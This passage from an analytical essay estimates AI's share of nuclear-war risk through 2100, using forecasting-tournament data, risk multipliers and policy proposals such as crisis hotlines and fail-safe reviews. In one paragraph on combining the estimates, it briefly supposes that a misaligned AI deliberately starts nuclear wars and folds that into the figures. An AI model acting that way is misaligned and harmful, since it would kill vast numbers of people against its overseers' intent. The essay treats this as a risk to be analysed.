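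The Complacents were probably underrepresented, because the AI researchers who attended were unusually interested in safety. Their argument is also weaker now than in 2017, because AI can now do many tasks that once seemed too complex for it, although data from real nuclear wars is still lacking.

Despite these differences, participants agreed that AI could seriously undermine nuclear stability by 2040. They also thought the danger would be greatest just after AI made something new possible, and that war would become less likely if AI systems eventually made fewer mistakes than people. The World Economic Forum's account of the workshops gives this possible benefit more prominence but places it far in the future.

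Few analysts expect AI to lower the risk overall in the near term. Slovic and Lin expect current systems to raise it by amplifying human blind spots, and most respondents in the 2026 practitioner survey expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely. Agahi thinks the effect depends on how reliable the systems are and on their safeguards, and Scharre and Depp see both risks and opportunities. Pruet and colleagues argue that so little is known about future AI that experts can reasonably hold incompatible views of how it will affect international security.

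On balance, AI seems more likely to raise the risk of nuclear war than to lower it. One careless government can create most of the dangers by itself, while many of the benefits require rivals to cooperate or at least adopt similar safeguards. The main exception is better warning, since a state can improve its own sensors alone.

A reasonable guess is that the more ordinary mechanisms lower the century's nuclear risk by about 5%: 3% from better warning, 1% from verification and 1% from intelligence and crisis advice. If there is a 10% chance that one of the larger changes removes 30% of the century's risk, that lowers the expected risk by another 3%. Part of this second 3% is already counted in the estimate for threats to retaliatory forces, which includes the possibility that rivals accept one state's superiority.

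## Whether the danger peaks on the approach to transformative AI

AI's dangers and benefits may come at different times. A rival's breakthrough could frighten a government within months, while better-tested software, new treaties and economic growth might take decades to make war less likely. In that case, nuclear war could be much more likely for a while and less likely afterwards, and an average over the whole century would hide both effects.

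### Hazard rates over time

If h₁ is the hazard rate in 2027, h₂ the rate in 2028 and so on, the chance of at least one nuclear catastrophe by the end of 2100 is

R = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h₇₄)

When the yearly rates are small, R is close to their sum. A constant 0.11% a year adds up to 8.1% over 74 years, close to the exact figure of 7.8%. The order of the years doesn't affect R, so a century with one very dangerous decade can have the same total risk as a century of steady, moderate danger.

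The median forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply a steady risk. Williams and colleagues put the average rate in the nuclear experts' forecasts at 0.11–0.12% a year, whether to 2030, 2050 or 2100. An expert who expected the hazard to triple from 2031 to 2045 and then fall to half its ordinary level would have answered roughly 1%, 6% and 8.5% for the three dates. The actual medians were 1%, 3.4% and 8%, so the typical forecaster expected no such peak.

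Forecasters who were sure that a dangerous period was coming, but thought it equally likely to start in any year, would also give a nearly constant rate, so the flat medians don't rule out a peak. The forecasters behind these medians also answered before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which gives no reason to prefer either group's rate.

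Older surveys can't show how the risk changes over time. Experts polled in 1997 implied an annual risk of 0.68%, and those polled in 2005 implied 2.2%. But the first group forecast any use of nuclear weapons in combat and the second any nuclear attack, which are much lower thresholds.

### Triple for 15 years, half for 59

Suppose AI triples the ordinary annual risk for 15 years and halves it for the other 59 years before 2100. The 15 years then carry as much risk as 45 ordinary years, and the 59 years as much as 29.5. The total is 74.5, compared with 74 without advances in AI. If the ordinary risk is 0.11% a year, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 rises from 7.8% to 7.9%.

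AI's net share of the century's risk is therefore less than 1%. Within the 15 years, its share is two thirds, because two of every three catastrophes would not have happened without AI. Those 15 years make up a fifth of the full period and contain 60% of its risk. Without subtracting the wars AI prevents later, its gross share for the century is 30/74.5, or 40%.

A government planning for the dangerous years should use the two-thirds figure, but the figure below 1% is the relevant one for judging whether ending AI progress early would have made the century safer from nuclear war.

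The result is sensitive to the length and height of the peak, and just as sensitive to what happens outside it:

| Peak | Hazard in the other years | AI's share inside the peak | AI's net share, 2027–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, tripled | Half | 67% | −49% |
| 5 years, ten times as high | Half | 90% | 12% |
| 15 years, doubled | Half | 50% | −24% |
| 15 years, tripled | Half | 67% | 1% |
| 15 years, five times as high | Half | 80% | 29% |
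| 30 years, tripled | Half | 67% | 34% |
| 15 years, tripled | Unchanged | 67% | 29% |
| 15 years, tripled | 20% higher | 67% | 36% |

A negative share means AI lowers the century's total risk. The same 15-year tripling can account for almost none of the risk or more than a third of it, depending on how high the risk is in the quieter years, which forecasters know least about.

The date of the peak matters too. AI can't halve the hazard until it has advanced, so a later peak leaves fewer safer years to offset it. If the 15 years begin in 2027, the net share is 1%. If they begin in 2040, with ordinary risk until then, the share is 9%, and if they begin in 2060, it is 19%.

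A tripling of the hazard is compatible with the shares estimated earlier for individual channels, because those shares are averages over many possible futures. The three channels most closely tied to the approach of transformative AI are threats to retaliatory forces (about 6%), shifts in national power (5%) and attacks on AI projects (2%). They overlap, so together they account for at most 13% of the century's risk. If all of that fell within one 15-year period, the average hazard in that period would be about 1.7 times the ordinary level. A tripling in about 37% of futures and no peak in the rest would produce the same average.

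### Why there might be a peak

A government that expects to fall behind has a reason to go to war before that happens, but the reason disappears once the shift in power is complete. Similarly, a government has little reason to sabotage an AI project by bombing its data center after the owner has finished the model and copied it elsewhere. Both motives therefore apply in the years just before a decisive advance, or in the years when a leader fears losing its monopoly.

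Military software is also least reliable when it is new. Its operators haven't yet learned when to distrust it, and rivals don't know how it behaves. Participants in RAND's 2017 workshops expected this pattern.

The third reason is that new weapons might arrive faster than the defenses against them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence has survived since 1945 partly through luck but largely because weapons developed slowly, giving each side time to protect its forces. It contrasts this with a hypothetical mid-1950s in which the United States had fully developed intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine. The United States would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet Union diversified its forces, and the Soviet Union to attack before it lost the chance. AI that compressed decades of military research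 into a few years could create a similar situation.

Such a peak could end because invention slowed and the lagging side caught up, or because one state got so far ahead that the others gave in. Only some endings would leave the danger in later years below its ordinary level.

### Why the rise might last, or never show

Better software doesn't remove the human limits that Slovic and Lin describe, such as psychic numbing, and a president in 2090 will have them too. A flawed intelligence summary could therefore be about as dangerous after transformative AI arrives as before.

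The warheads and launch procedures that governments adopt during a peak in danger would also outlast it. If invention never slows, each new sensor or weapon could bring another period of danger before countermeasures are ready, and the century would have a series of small peaks instead of one large one.

The discussion below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* includes a bleaker possibility. Once machines run a country's industry, its leaders no longer depend on civilians for its power, so they may risk more civilian lives for strategic gains. Threats of retaliation would then deter them less. The concern is speculative, and it applies more to autocracies than to governments that face elections.

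One argument for expecting no visible effect is that armed forces change slowly. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that militaries gain less from inventions than from working them into training, doctrine and routines. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies, rather than to a separate species. If AI spreads as those technologies did, rivals will have years to watch each other adopt it, and none will suddenly fall behind.

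Each of these cases fits some channels better than others. Fear of a closing window should raise the risk temporarily, while misleading warnings should have a lasting effect. The argument from slow adoption is convincing for weapons and command systems, which take years to build and install. It is weaker for fear, because a government can become alarmed about a rival's AI before either military has used it.

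### When a peak might fall

Forecasts of the relevant advances now differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

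Multiplying those medians gives a rough 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The panel may be underestimating the pace of progress, though. When the survey opened, AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people up to 1.5 hours. The experts expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but a new Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

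The most important evidence since then comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Its November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from growing over the next year.

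The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main reasons for the conclusion. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which uses public data, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models.

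Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers' labor must speed up about tenfold to double the pace of AI progress. AI capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because new ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

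In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project all expect an AI that replaces a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will follow before 2028. Both forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown.

Their forecast dates change quickly, which is a reason for caution. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group judged that progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. By November, it estimated that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of that scenario. Under its most aggressive model, an acceleration as large as the one the group inferred from METR's report had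 less than a 4% chance.

Narayanan disputes that automating tasks will lead to an intelligence explosion. He points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet companies still need engineers and the benefits to users remain unclear. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they will keep doing the work that is hard to specify. Naam is also skeptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), though he wrote it before METR published its findings.

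An automated AI laboratory would not immediately change the nuclear balance. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would still need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. The lead might also be short, since Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. But rival governments could become afraid sooner. Biddle reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and warned publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A government that takes such statements literally already has a reason for alarm.

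METR's findings justify moving the panel's dates earlier, but they cover one company and mostly tasks with clear answers. If the danger peaks, the peak will more likely than not begin before 2040, with dangers driven by fear coming first and threats to retaliatory forces following several years later.

### Signs that a peak has begun

Fifteen years without a nuclear catastrophe would provide almost no evidence about whether the annual risk had risen. The chance of getting through that period is 98% at a risk of 0.11% a year and 95% at triple that rate. Someone who began by thinking a tripling and no change equally likely would still give the tripling a 49% chance afterwards.

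Near misses are more common and therefore more informative. Suppose serious incidents caused by faulty AI intelligence, like the false report about the Chinese ship, normally happen once every two years, and a peak triples the rate. The chance of six or more in five years would rise from 4% to 76%. But secrecy makes these incidents hard to count. The ship incident became public only through leaks, so a higher count could reflect more leaks rather than more incidents.

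Several events of 2026 suggest that the danger is rising, but older rivalries are enough to explain all of them without AI. Besides the end of New START and France's buildup, Perry World House lists a Chinese missile test in the Pacific in July, the third since the 1980s. In August the American defense official Elbridge Colby said the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" for managing nuclear escalation.

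Changes that cost a government something and make sense mainly as a response to AI would be better evidence:

- China merges its AI projects under state control and gives them priority for computing power. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found no sign of this by August.
- A nuclear state keeps more missile trucks outside their garrisons or more submarines at sea in peacetime, or puts bombers back on alert, soon after a rival's AI advance.
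- A government cites a rival's AI when it shortens its launch procedures or delegates launch authority.
- A nuclear state threatens another's data centers, or someone sabotages a major training run and the victim blames a rival government.

Any one of these signs could have another cause, but several appearing within a year or two, in more than one country, would be strong evidence that the hazard had risen. They would probably appear before people agreed that transformative AI had arrived.

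## Adding the channels into one estimate

Multiplying the middle estimates for AI's dangers and benefits puts AI's net share of nuclear risk at about 16% for 2027–2100 and about 23% for the next 20 years. Most of the inputs are judgments, so the steps below let readers substitute their own numbers.

### The starting risk

As a baseline, superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%, and nuclear experts put it at 8%. The organizers asked about such a war regardless of its cause, so both figures should already include the risk from AI.

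It is less clear how much thought the forecasters gave to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* (XPT is the tournament) lists transformative AI as one of seven uncertainties outside the main disputes, along with how well people could adapt to a nuclear winter.

Whether the forecasts already account for AI affects the size of the risk but not AI's share of it. Suppose AI raises nuclear risk by 19%, as the middle estimates imply. If the experts' 8% already includes that increase, the risk without further AI advances is 6.7%, and AI adds 1.3 percentage points. If the experts ignored AI, the total risk is 9.5%, and AI adds 1.5 points. The same calculations using the superforecasters' estimate give 0.6 and 0.7 points.

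Applying the same share to wars that kill 10 million people assumes that AI raises the risk of larger and smaller wars by the same proportion. That may not hold for limited nuclear use. Faster fighting, for example, might add many limited strikes but few catastrophes. Forecasters consider limited use much more likely. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 4% chance that a single nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, eight times their figure for the death of a tenth of humanity.

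### Seven multipliers

Each multiplier below compares the actual future with one in which AI stays at its late-2026 level. A value of 1.05 means the channel raises nuclear risk by 5% on average across all futures, including those where it never matters. The middle values use the earlier shares, lightly rounded, as if they were increases, because a small share of the risk nearly equals the corresponding increase (a 7% share is a 7.5% increase).

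| Channel | When it acts | Low | Middle | High | Middle, 2027–2046 | Basis for the middle and high values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, intelligence and command | Throughout | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.07 | Survey answers on keeping high-risk AI out of NC3 |
| Escalation speed | Throughout | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.03 | Assumption |
| Threats to retaliatory forces | Mostly after 2035 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.40 | 1.04 | Assumption, informed by studies of submarines and missiles |
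| Changes in posture | Strongest before 2050 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.04 | Assumption, informed by China's buildup |
| Shifts in national power | Mostly before 2050 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.10 | Survey for the US–China part of the risk, assumption for the rest |
| Attacks on AI projects | Mostly before 2050 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.02 | Assumption |
| Ways AI lowers the risk | Grows over time | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 | Assumption |

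The low values, the dates and the 20-year values are all assumptions too. Only the first row is based directly on forecasts of an AI policy's effect, and that policy's scope differs somewhat from the channel's.

The figure for escalation speed comes from the earlier model of mistaken strikes. In that model, a shorter time to respond accounted for about 8% of a war's nuclear risk if leaders had a 1% chance of answering an uncorrected mistake with nuclear weapons, and about 45% if they had a 10% chance. If conventional wars between nuclear powers lead to half of all nuclear catastrophes, and two thirds of the speedup is still to come, then speed accounts for 3% of total risk with the 1% chance and 15% with the 10% chance. These shares correspond to multipliers of 1.03 and 1.18.

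The middle values for posture, attacks on AI projects and AI's benefits are each a point closer to 1 than the earlier estimates, to allow for overlaps with other channels. The low value for posture is below 1 because some responses to fear, such as stronger silos, make war less likely.

A question in the appendix to the 2024 nuclear survey allows a rough check. Williams and colleagues asked whether a panel of experts would agree in 2030 that nuclear weapons and their command systems had become significantly more vulnerable to non-nuclear threats. The panel would consider cyberattacks, accurate conventional missiles and data analysis that helps to find mobile launchers and submarines. The median superforecaster gave this a 50% chance and would multiply the forecast of nuclear catastrophe by 1.1 if it happened. The earlier formula for conditional forecasts, p(k − 1)/(1 − p), then gives a 10%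 share. The median expert gave it a 60% chance but would not change the forecast, so the share is zero.

The two groups swapped positions on entanglement. The median expert gave a 60% chance that conventional and nuclear systems would become significantly more intertwined, with a multiplier of 1.1, which implies a 15% share. The median superforecaster saw no effect. The published multipliers are rounded to one decimal place, so the experts' 15% could be anywhere from 7.5% to 22.5%. AI would be only one of several causes of greater entanglement. If it caused a fifth of the increase, its share would be about 3%, the same as the middle value for speed.

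These answers are too coarse to confirm any row of the table, and they are conditional forecasts, not causal estimates. But they count against very large values and give some support for treating launches by machine as a small part of the danger. Neither group's median forecast would change if all the declared nuclear states promised to keep humans in control of launches, but an agreement not to carry out cyberattacks on NC3 would lower the median expert's forecast by 10%.

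### The combined result

If the channels cause separate wars, their effects add. Over the century, the six harmful channels raise a starting risk of 1 by 0.25 (0.07 + 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.01), and the benefits lower it by 0.07, for a total of 1.18.

If the channels amplify one another, their effects multiply:

1.07 × 1.03 × 1.06 × 1.03 × 1.05 × 1.01 × 0.93 = 1.187

AI's net share is then 0.187/1.187, or 16%. Removing the six harmful channels while keeping the benefits would lower the risk from 1.187 to 0.93, so AI's gross share is 22%.

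| Period | Rule | Risk, where 1 = AI stays at its late-2026 level | Gross share | Net share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2046 | Adding | 1.27 | 24% | 21% |
| 2027–2046 | Multiplying | 1.30 | 25% | 23% |
| 2027–2100 | Adding | 1.18 | 21% | 15% |
| 2027–2100 | Multiplying | 1.19 | 22% | 16% |

Adding the channels and multiplying them give nearly the same total when the multipliers are close to 1. But with every channel at its high value, adding gives a total risk of 2.16 and multiplying gives 2.81.

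The gap between AI's gross and net contributions is narrower in the first 20 years because the benefits take longer to arrive. At the experts' rate of about 0.12% a year, the risk over those 20 years is about 2.4%, and AI's net contribution is about half a percentage point. At the superforecasters' rate, AI's net contribution is about 0.3 points.

The table leaves out wars that a misaligned AI starts on purpose, because many people already count those as AI risk. Hadshar reports that in the same tournament, superforecasters put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, and AI experts put it at 12%. If we assume that one in 20 of those catastrophes is a nuclear war, such wars would make up about 3% of the superforecasters' nuclear risk and 8% of the nuclear experts'. Including them would raise AI's net share for the century from 16% to 18% using the superforecasters' figures,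 or to 22% using the experts'.

The one-in-20 figure is a guess, and the tournament's rules are a reason to keep it low. The tournament counted nuclear weapons as the cause of a catastrophe only if their failure to work would have made it much less likely. If an AI used nuclear weapons but could have killed as many people by other means, the catastrophe would not meet that test.

### Which inputs matter most

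Changing one channel at a time, with the others at their middle values, moves the century's net share as follows:

| Channel changed | Net share at its low value | Net share at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Ways AI lowers the risk | −4% | 21% |
| Threats to retaliatory forces | 12% | 36% |
| Warning, intelligence and command | 11% | 28% |
| Escalation speed | 13% | 26% |
| Changes in posture | 11% | 25% |
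| Shifts in national power | 12% | 22% |
| Attacks on AI projects | 15% | 19% |

AI's benefits affect the estimate most, and they are the only input that can make the share negative on its own. The low value of 0.75 assumes that better warning, verification and crisis advice cut the risk by 12%, and that there is a 30% chance of a larger change that halves the risk, such as a coalition that ends nuclear rivalry. Nobody has good evidence for the 30% figure.

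Threats to retaliatory forces are a close second. Their high value comes from the earlier case in which AI has a 40% chance of doubling the century's risk, and the research on submarines can't rule out that case after 2050. Warning and command is third, and its spread comes mainly from the disagreement between experts and superforecasters about the NC3 policy.

Attacks on AI projects barely affect the combined estimate. The probability that a government would order one is among the least certain numbers in the subject, but the plausible effects of this channel are all small.

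The net share is −32% with every input at its low value and 64% with every input at its high value. Neither is likely, because all seven guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the usual rule for combining them would give a range of about −7% to 42%. The true range is probably wider, because the pace of AI progress affects most of the channels together. A very fast advance would frighten rivals, expose missile launchers and shift national power.

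The high values also lie further from the middle values than most of the low ones do, which raises the expected risk. Suppose each channel has a 10% chance of its low value, an 80% chance of its middle value and a 10% chance of its high value. Averaging each channel's multipliers before combining the channels then raises the net share from 16% to 20% and the gross share from 22% to 27%. A fair summary of the net share for the century is therefore 15% to 20%, and the top of that range better fits the view that the extreme cases deserve serious weight.

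### Other published estimates

Few published works estimate how much AI adds to nuclear risk. The closest to such an estimate is in Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* (2023), a blog post by Oliver Guest. Assuming that transformative AI does not arrive, he thought nuclear war over the next 30 years was about 30% more likely than it would be if AI had none of the effects he discusses. On that estimate, those effects account for 0.3/1.3, or about 23%, of the risk of nuclear war over that period.

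Guest assigned about 45% of the increase to weaker second-strike capability, 30% to handing launch decisions to machines, 20% to worse information for leaders and 5% to autonomous weapons. He called these numbers subjective and not based on any formal model, and most of his reading dated from early 2022.

His 23% is close to the gross share above, but that is partly a coincidence. He excluded transformative AI, so the fair comparison leaves out power shifts and attacks on AI projects. The other four harmful channels together give a gross share of 16% for the next 20 years.

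Part of the remaining gap comes from his comparison world, which removes the effects of existing AI as well as future AI. Another part comes from the 30% he gave to delegated launches, which looks too high. Guest pointed out that rivals could not easily check whether a state had handed its launch decision to a machine, so a state that wanted a more frightening deterrent could bluff. AI Frontiers is even more dismissive of delegated launches and ranks arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed above them, though it gives no figures. Some of Guest's 30% covers the danger that people defer too readily to an automated adviser, which is harder to dismiss. Removing three quarters of the 30% would lower his increase to 23% and his share to 19%.

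Aird and Aldred's ratings put the channels in a similar order to Guest's, though they did not estimate percentages. They rated better detection of nuclear launchers "medium/high" in importance, and autonomous weapons and AI in NC3 only "medium". Their work, like Guest's, came out of Rethink Priorities, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if the two groups were unconnected. Maas and colleagues described six ways in which military AI could make nuclear escalation more likely.

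In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), forecasters gave a 22% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to nuclear war. On a separate question, forecasters gave a 25% chance that it will be due to a failure of AI. The answers across the series at one point added up to about 150%, either because one catastrophe can have two causes or because different people answered different questions. A nuclear war that AI helped to start might count toward both figures, but they don't show how often forecasters had such a war in mind.

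The 2026 expert panel's 67% looks much higher than any of these, largely because it covers all kinds of catastrophe and applies only to futures with rapid AI progress.

The panel's answers might still seem to set a minimum for AI's share of nuclear risk. In the rapid world, catastrophes unrelated to AI come to about five percentage points. The tournament's nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity at 8%. If they were right, at least three of those eight points, or 38%, would have to be AI-related.

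That argument fails because the two groups evidently disagree about nuclear war itself. In the slow world, the panel's total for catastrophes of every kind is just under 7%, so it can't include an 8% nuclear risk. With the superforecasters' 4%, all of the nuclear risk would fit within the five points unrelated to AI, and the panel's answers would be consistent with AI accounting for none of it.

The panel is more informative about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if AI progresses rapidly, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Half of the AI-related risk through 2100 would therefore fall in the first third of that period. The multipliers above spread the harm more evenly. If half of the nuclear risk that AI adds also fell before 2050, the net share for the next 20 years would rise from 21% to 26% under the adding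 rule, while the century's share would stay the same.

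## Whether nuclear security becomes part of AI risk reduction

Even if AI accounts for 15% to 20% of nuclear risk, nuclear security work need not devote the same share to AI. Testing the software in a warning system can prevent only the wars that the software would have helped to start, while a hotline between two leaders can clear up a misunderstanding whether it began with a chatbot, a faulty satellite or a nervous general.

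### Causes and remedies

The median expert in the 2024 nuclear survey expected a new crisis communications network to cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25%. If that estimate is right, the network works equally well against every cause of war, and AI's gross share of the risk is 22%, then 5.5 of those 25 points come from preventing wars that AI would have caused and 19.5 come from preventing other wars. A measure that only halved AI's contribution would cut the total risk by 11%, which is twice the network's reduction in AI-caused risk but less than half of its total reduction.

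More generally, let *s* be AI's gross share. A measure that removes a fraction *a* of AI's contribution beats one that removes a fraction *g* of all nuclear risk only if

s × a > g

If AI contributes 22% of the risk (*s*) and the network would cut the risk by 25% (*g*), even a measure that removed AI's entire contribution would reduce the risk less than the network. The median superforecaster expected the network to cut the risk by 15%. To match that, an AI measure would have to remove 68% of AI's contribution.

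The assumption that a hotline works equally well against every cause of nuclear war is rough. A hotline could expose a false intelligence report within minutes, but it would do little to stop a government that had decided to attack before a rival's AI put it at a disadvantage.

A funder who cares mainly about AI can use the same split. On these numbers, about a fifth of the network's benefit is AI risk reduction, so calling the whole project AI safety work would be the kind of relabeling that Ord warned about.

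### What forecasters would pay for

Williams and colleagues asked participants to rank nine policies, six of them general and three specific to one rivalry. Participants ranked them once by how much they wanted each policy adopted, and once by how much they wanted a nonprofit to receive $500 million to promote it. Three general policies came out on top in the funding ranking:

- The crisis communications network would give the leaders of all nine nuclear states an encrypted link that survives damage to other systems. One proposed version is CATALINK, from the Institute for Security and Technology.
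- In a fail-safe review, each nuclear state would search its own forces for ways that a false alarm, a malfunction or a human error could lead to a launch, and then plan repairs.
- The AI risk assessment is the five-power agreement to keep high-risk AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

The table gives each median or percentage for experts first and superforecasters second:

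| Policy | Cut in risk if adopted | Chance of adoption | Chance with $500 million | Participants who ranked it in their top three for funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% / 15% | 15% / 10% | 25% / 18% | 70% / 77% |
| Fail-safe reviews | 20% / 10% | 15% / 7% | 30% / 10% | 61% / 62% |
| AI risk assessment | 20% / 7% | 20% / 9% | 30% / 12% | 52% / 46% |

The median expert expected the AI policy to cut the risk as much as fail-safe reviews would, but experts ranked it lower when asked which policies they wanted adopted. Only 39% put it in their top three, slightly fewer than chose the nuclear test ban.

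Multiplying the extra chance of adoption by the cut in risk gives a rough value for the $500 million. On the experts' medians, the money would lower the risk by similar amounts if spent on fail-safe reviews (3%), the network (2.5%) or the AI policy (2%). On the superforecasters' medians, it would lower the risk by far more if spent on the network (1.2%) than on the reviews (0.3%) or the AI policy (0.2%).

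Products of medians are unreliable. Williams and colleagues also caution against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because unlikely wars with far more than 10 million deaths probably account for much of the value of prevention, and the survey did not ask about them. This omission is a serious problem for calculating lives saved per dollar. It matters less for comparing the three policies, unless one of them is especially good at preventing the largest wars.

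Participants who doubted the network pointed out that some governments already leave hotlines unanswered. Those who doubted fail-safe reviews thought accidents contribute little to the total risk, because most of it comes from leaders who choose to use nuclear weapons. Many also questioned whether a nonprofit's money could change the minds of major powers about national security.

The rankings probably understate support for work on AI, because the categories overlap. A government that reviews its warning system for false alarms has to examine the system's software, and some participants favored fail-safe reviews partly because the reviews would push states to look for dangers from AI and cyberattacks. The survey also dates from 2024, when AI was much weaker, so a new one might rank the AI policy higher. But participants who had become more worried about AI errors would also have more reason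 to want a hotline.

### How nuclear organizations have moved

Several established nuclear organizations have started working on AI since 2025, mostly by extending existing programs. The clearest case is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which already promoted fail-safe reviews. In September 2026, Isabelle Williams, a senior director there, called for "AI-informed" reviews in every nuclear state.

She argues that older reviews relied on assumptions that AI may break. They assumed that systems mostly behave as their designers intended, that people make the important judgments, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Reviewers could also examine a piece of hardware by itself, whereas AI can affect intelligence, targeting and planning at once.

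The Arms Control Association mixes old and new proposals. In September, its director, Daryl Kimball, called for a binding commitment to human control of nuclear weapons and for technical talks on "firebreaks", which would automatically block AI-enabled steps toward nuclear escalation. He also made two proposals that arms control advocates could have made in 1985, asking nuclear states to move away from rapid retaliation and to declare that their weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack.

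The Federation of American Scientists held a meeting on nuclear weapons in February 2026 as part of its "AI x Global Risk Nexus" project. The resulting policy options include tests designed for nuclear uses of AI, which would assess the people and the software together. The federation also wants the government to start with uses such as maintenance and to require a new review before any tool moves closer to launch decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology began its AI Risk Barometer, which produced the 2026 practitioner survey, in October 2025. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that 72% of those who answered the survey's nuclear questions supported confidence-building measures specific to AI, and 62% supported red lines on particular uses.

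Other organizations are still deciding what to do. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* brought together 20 specialists on 13 July 2026, partly to discuss the organization's future activities. Perry World House has launched a project to find agreements on AI and nuclear weapons that the United States, China and the other nuclear powers might accept.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded both the federation's meeting and the practitioner survey. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also supports AI safety research, funded the 2024 forecasting study. The funding does not discredit the results, and the forecasting study's results did not favor the AI policy. But because the two nuclear organizations took up AI with money from the same AI-focused donor, their shift is only weak evidence that nuclear specialists have independently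 concluded that AI deserves more attention.

### The Rome Declaration

The most prominent attempt to combine nuclear security with AI risk reduction is the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), usually called the Rome Declaration. It came out of a three-day conference at the Vatican in July. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 200 people attended, including nuclear researchers, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Over a dozen Nobel laureates signed the text in Rome on 16 July, according to *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026).

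A year earlier, about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts had met in Chicago and issued *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). Participants in Chicago also called for international dialogue on AI, but their main subject was nuclear war, whereas the Rome meeting focused equally on both.

The signatories want both a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems and fail-safe reviews that cover manipulation by AI. They also call for limits on AI in general: a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced development and a ban on fully automated self-improvement unless people can monitor and halt it.

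In its longest list of nuclear measures, the declaration calls on governments to lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide, abandon launch on warning, strengthen crisis communications and resume arms control talks. The list does not mention AI, but all of these measures would reduce the danger from AI as well as from older causes.

The text does not define "reckless", so a government could sign such a treaty and consider its own systems responsible. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration a useful starting point and said its practical value depends on governments turning it into rules and developers making the relevant systems transparent.

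### What the two fields could offer each other

The best argument for bringing the fields closer together is that each lacks knowledge the other has. Williams writes that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting called this a translation problem. An engineer may not anticipate how a model will behave in a command center during a crisis, and an official can't write precise rules for current models without knowing what they can do.

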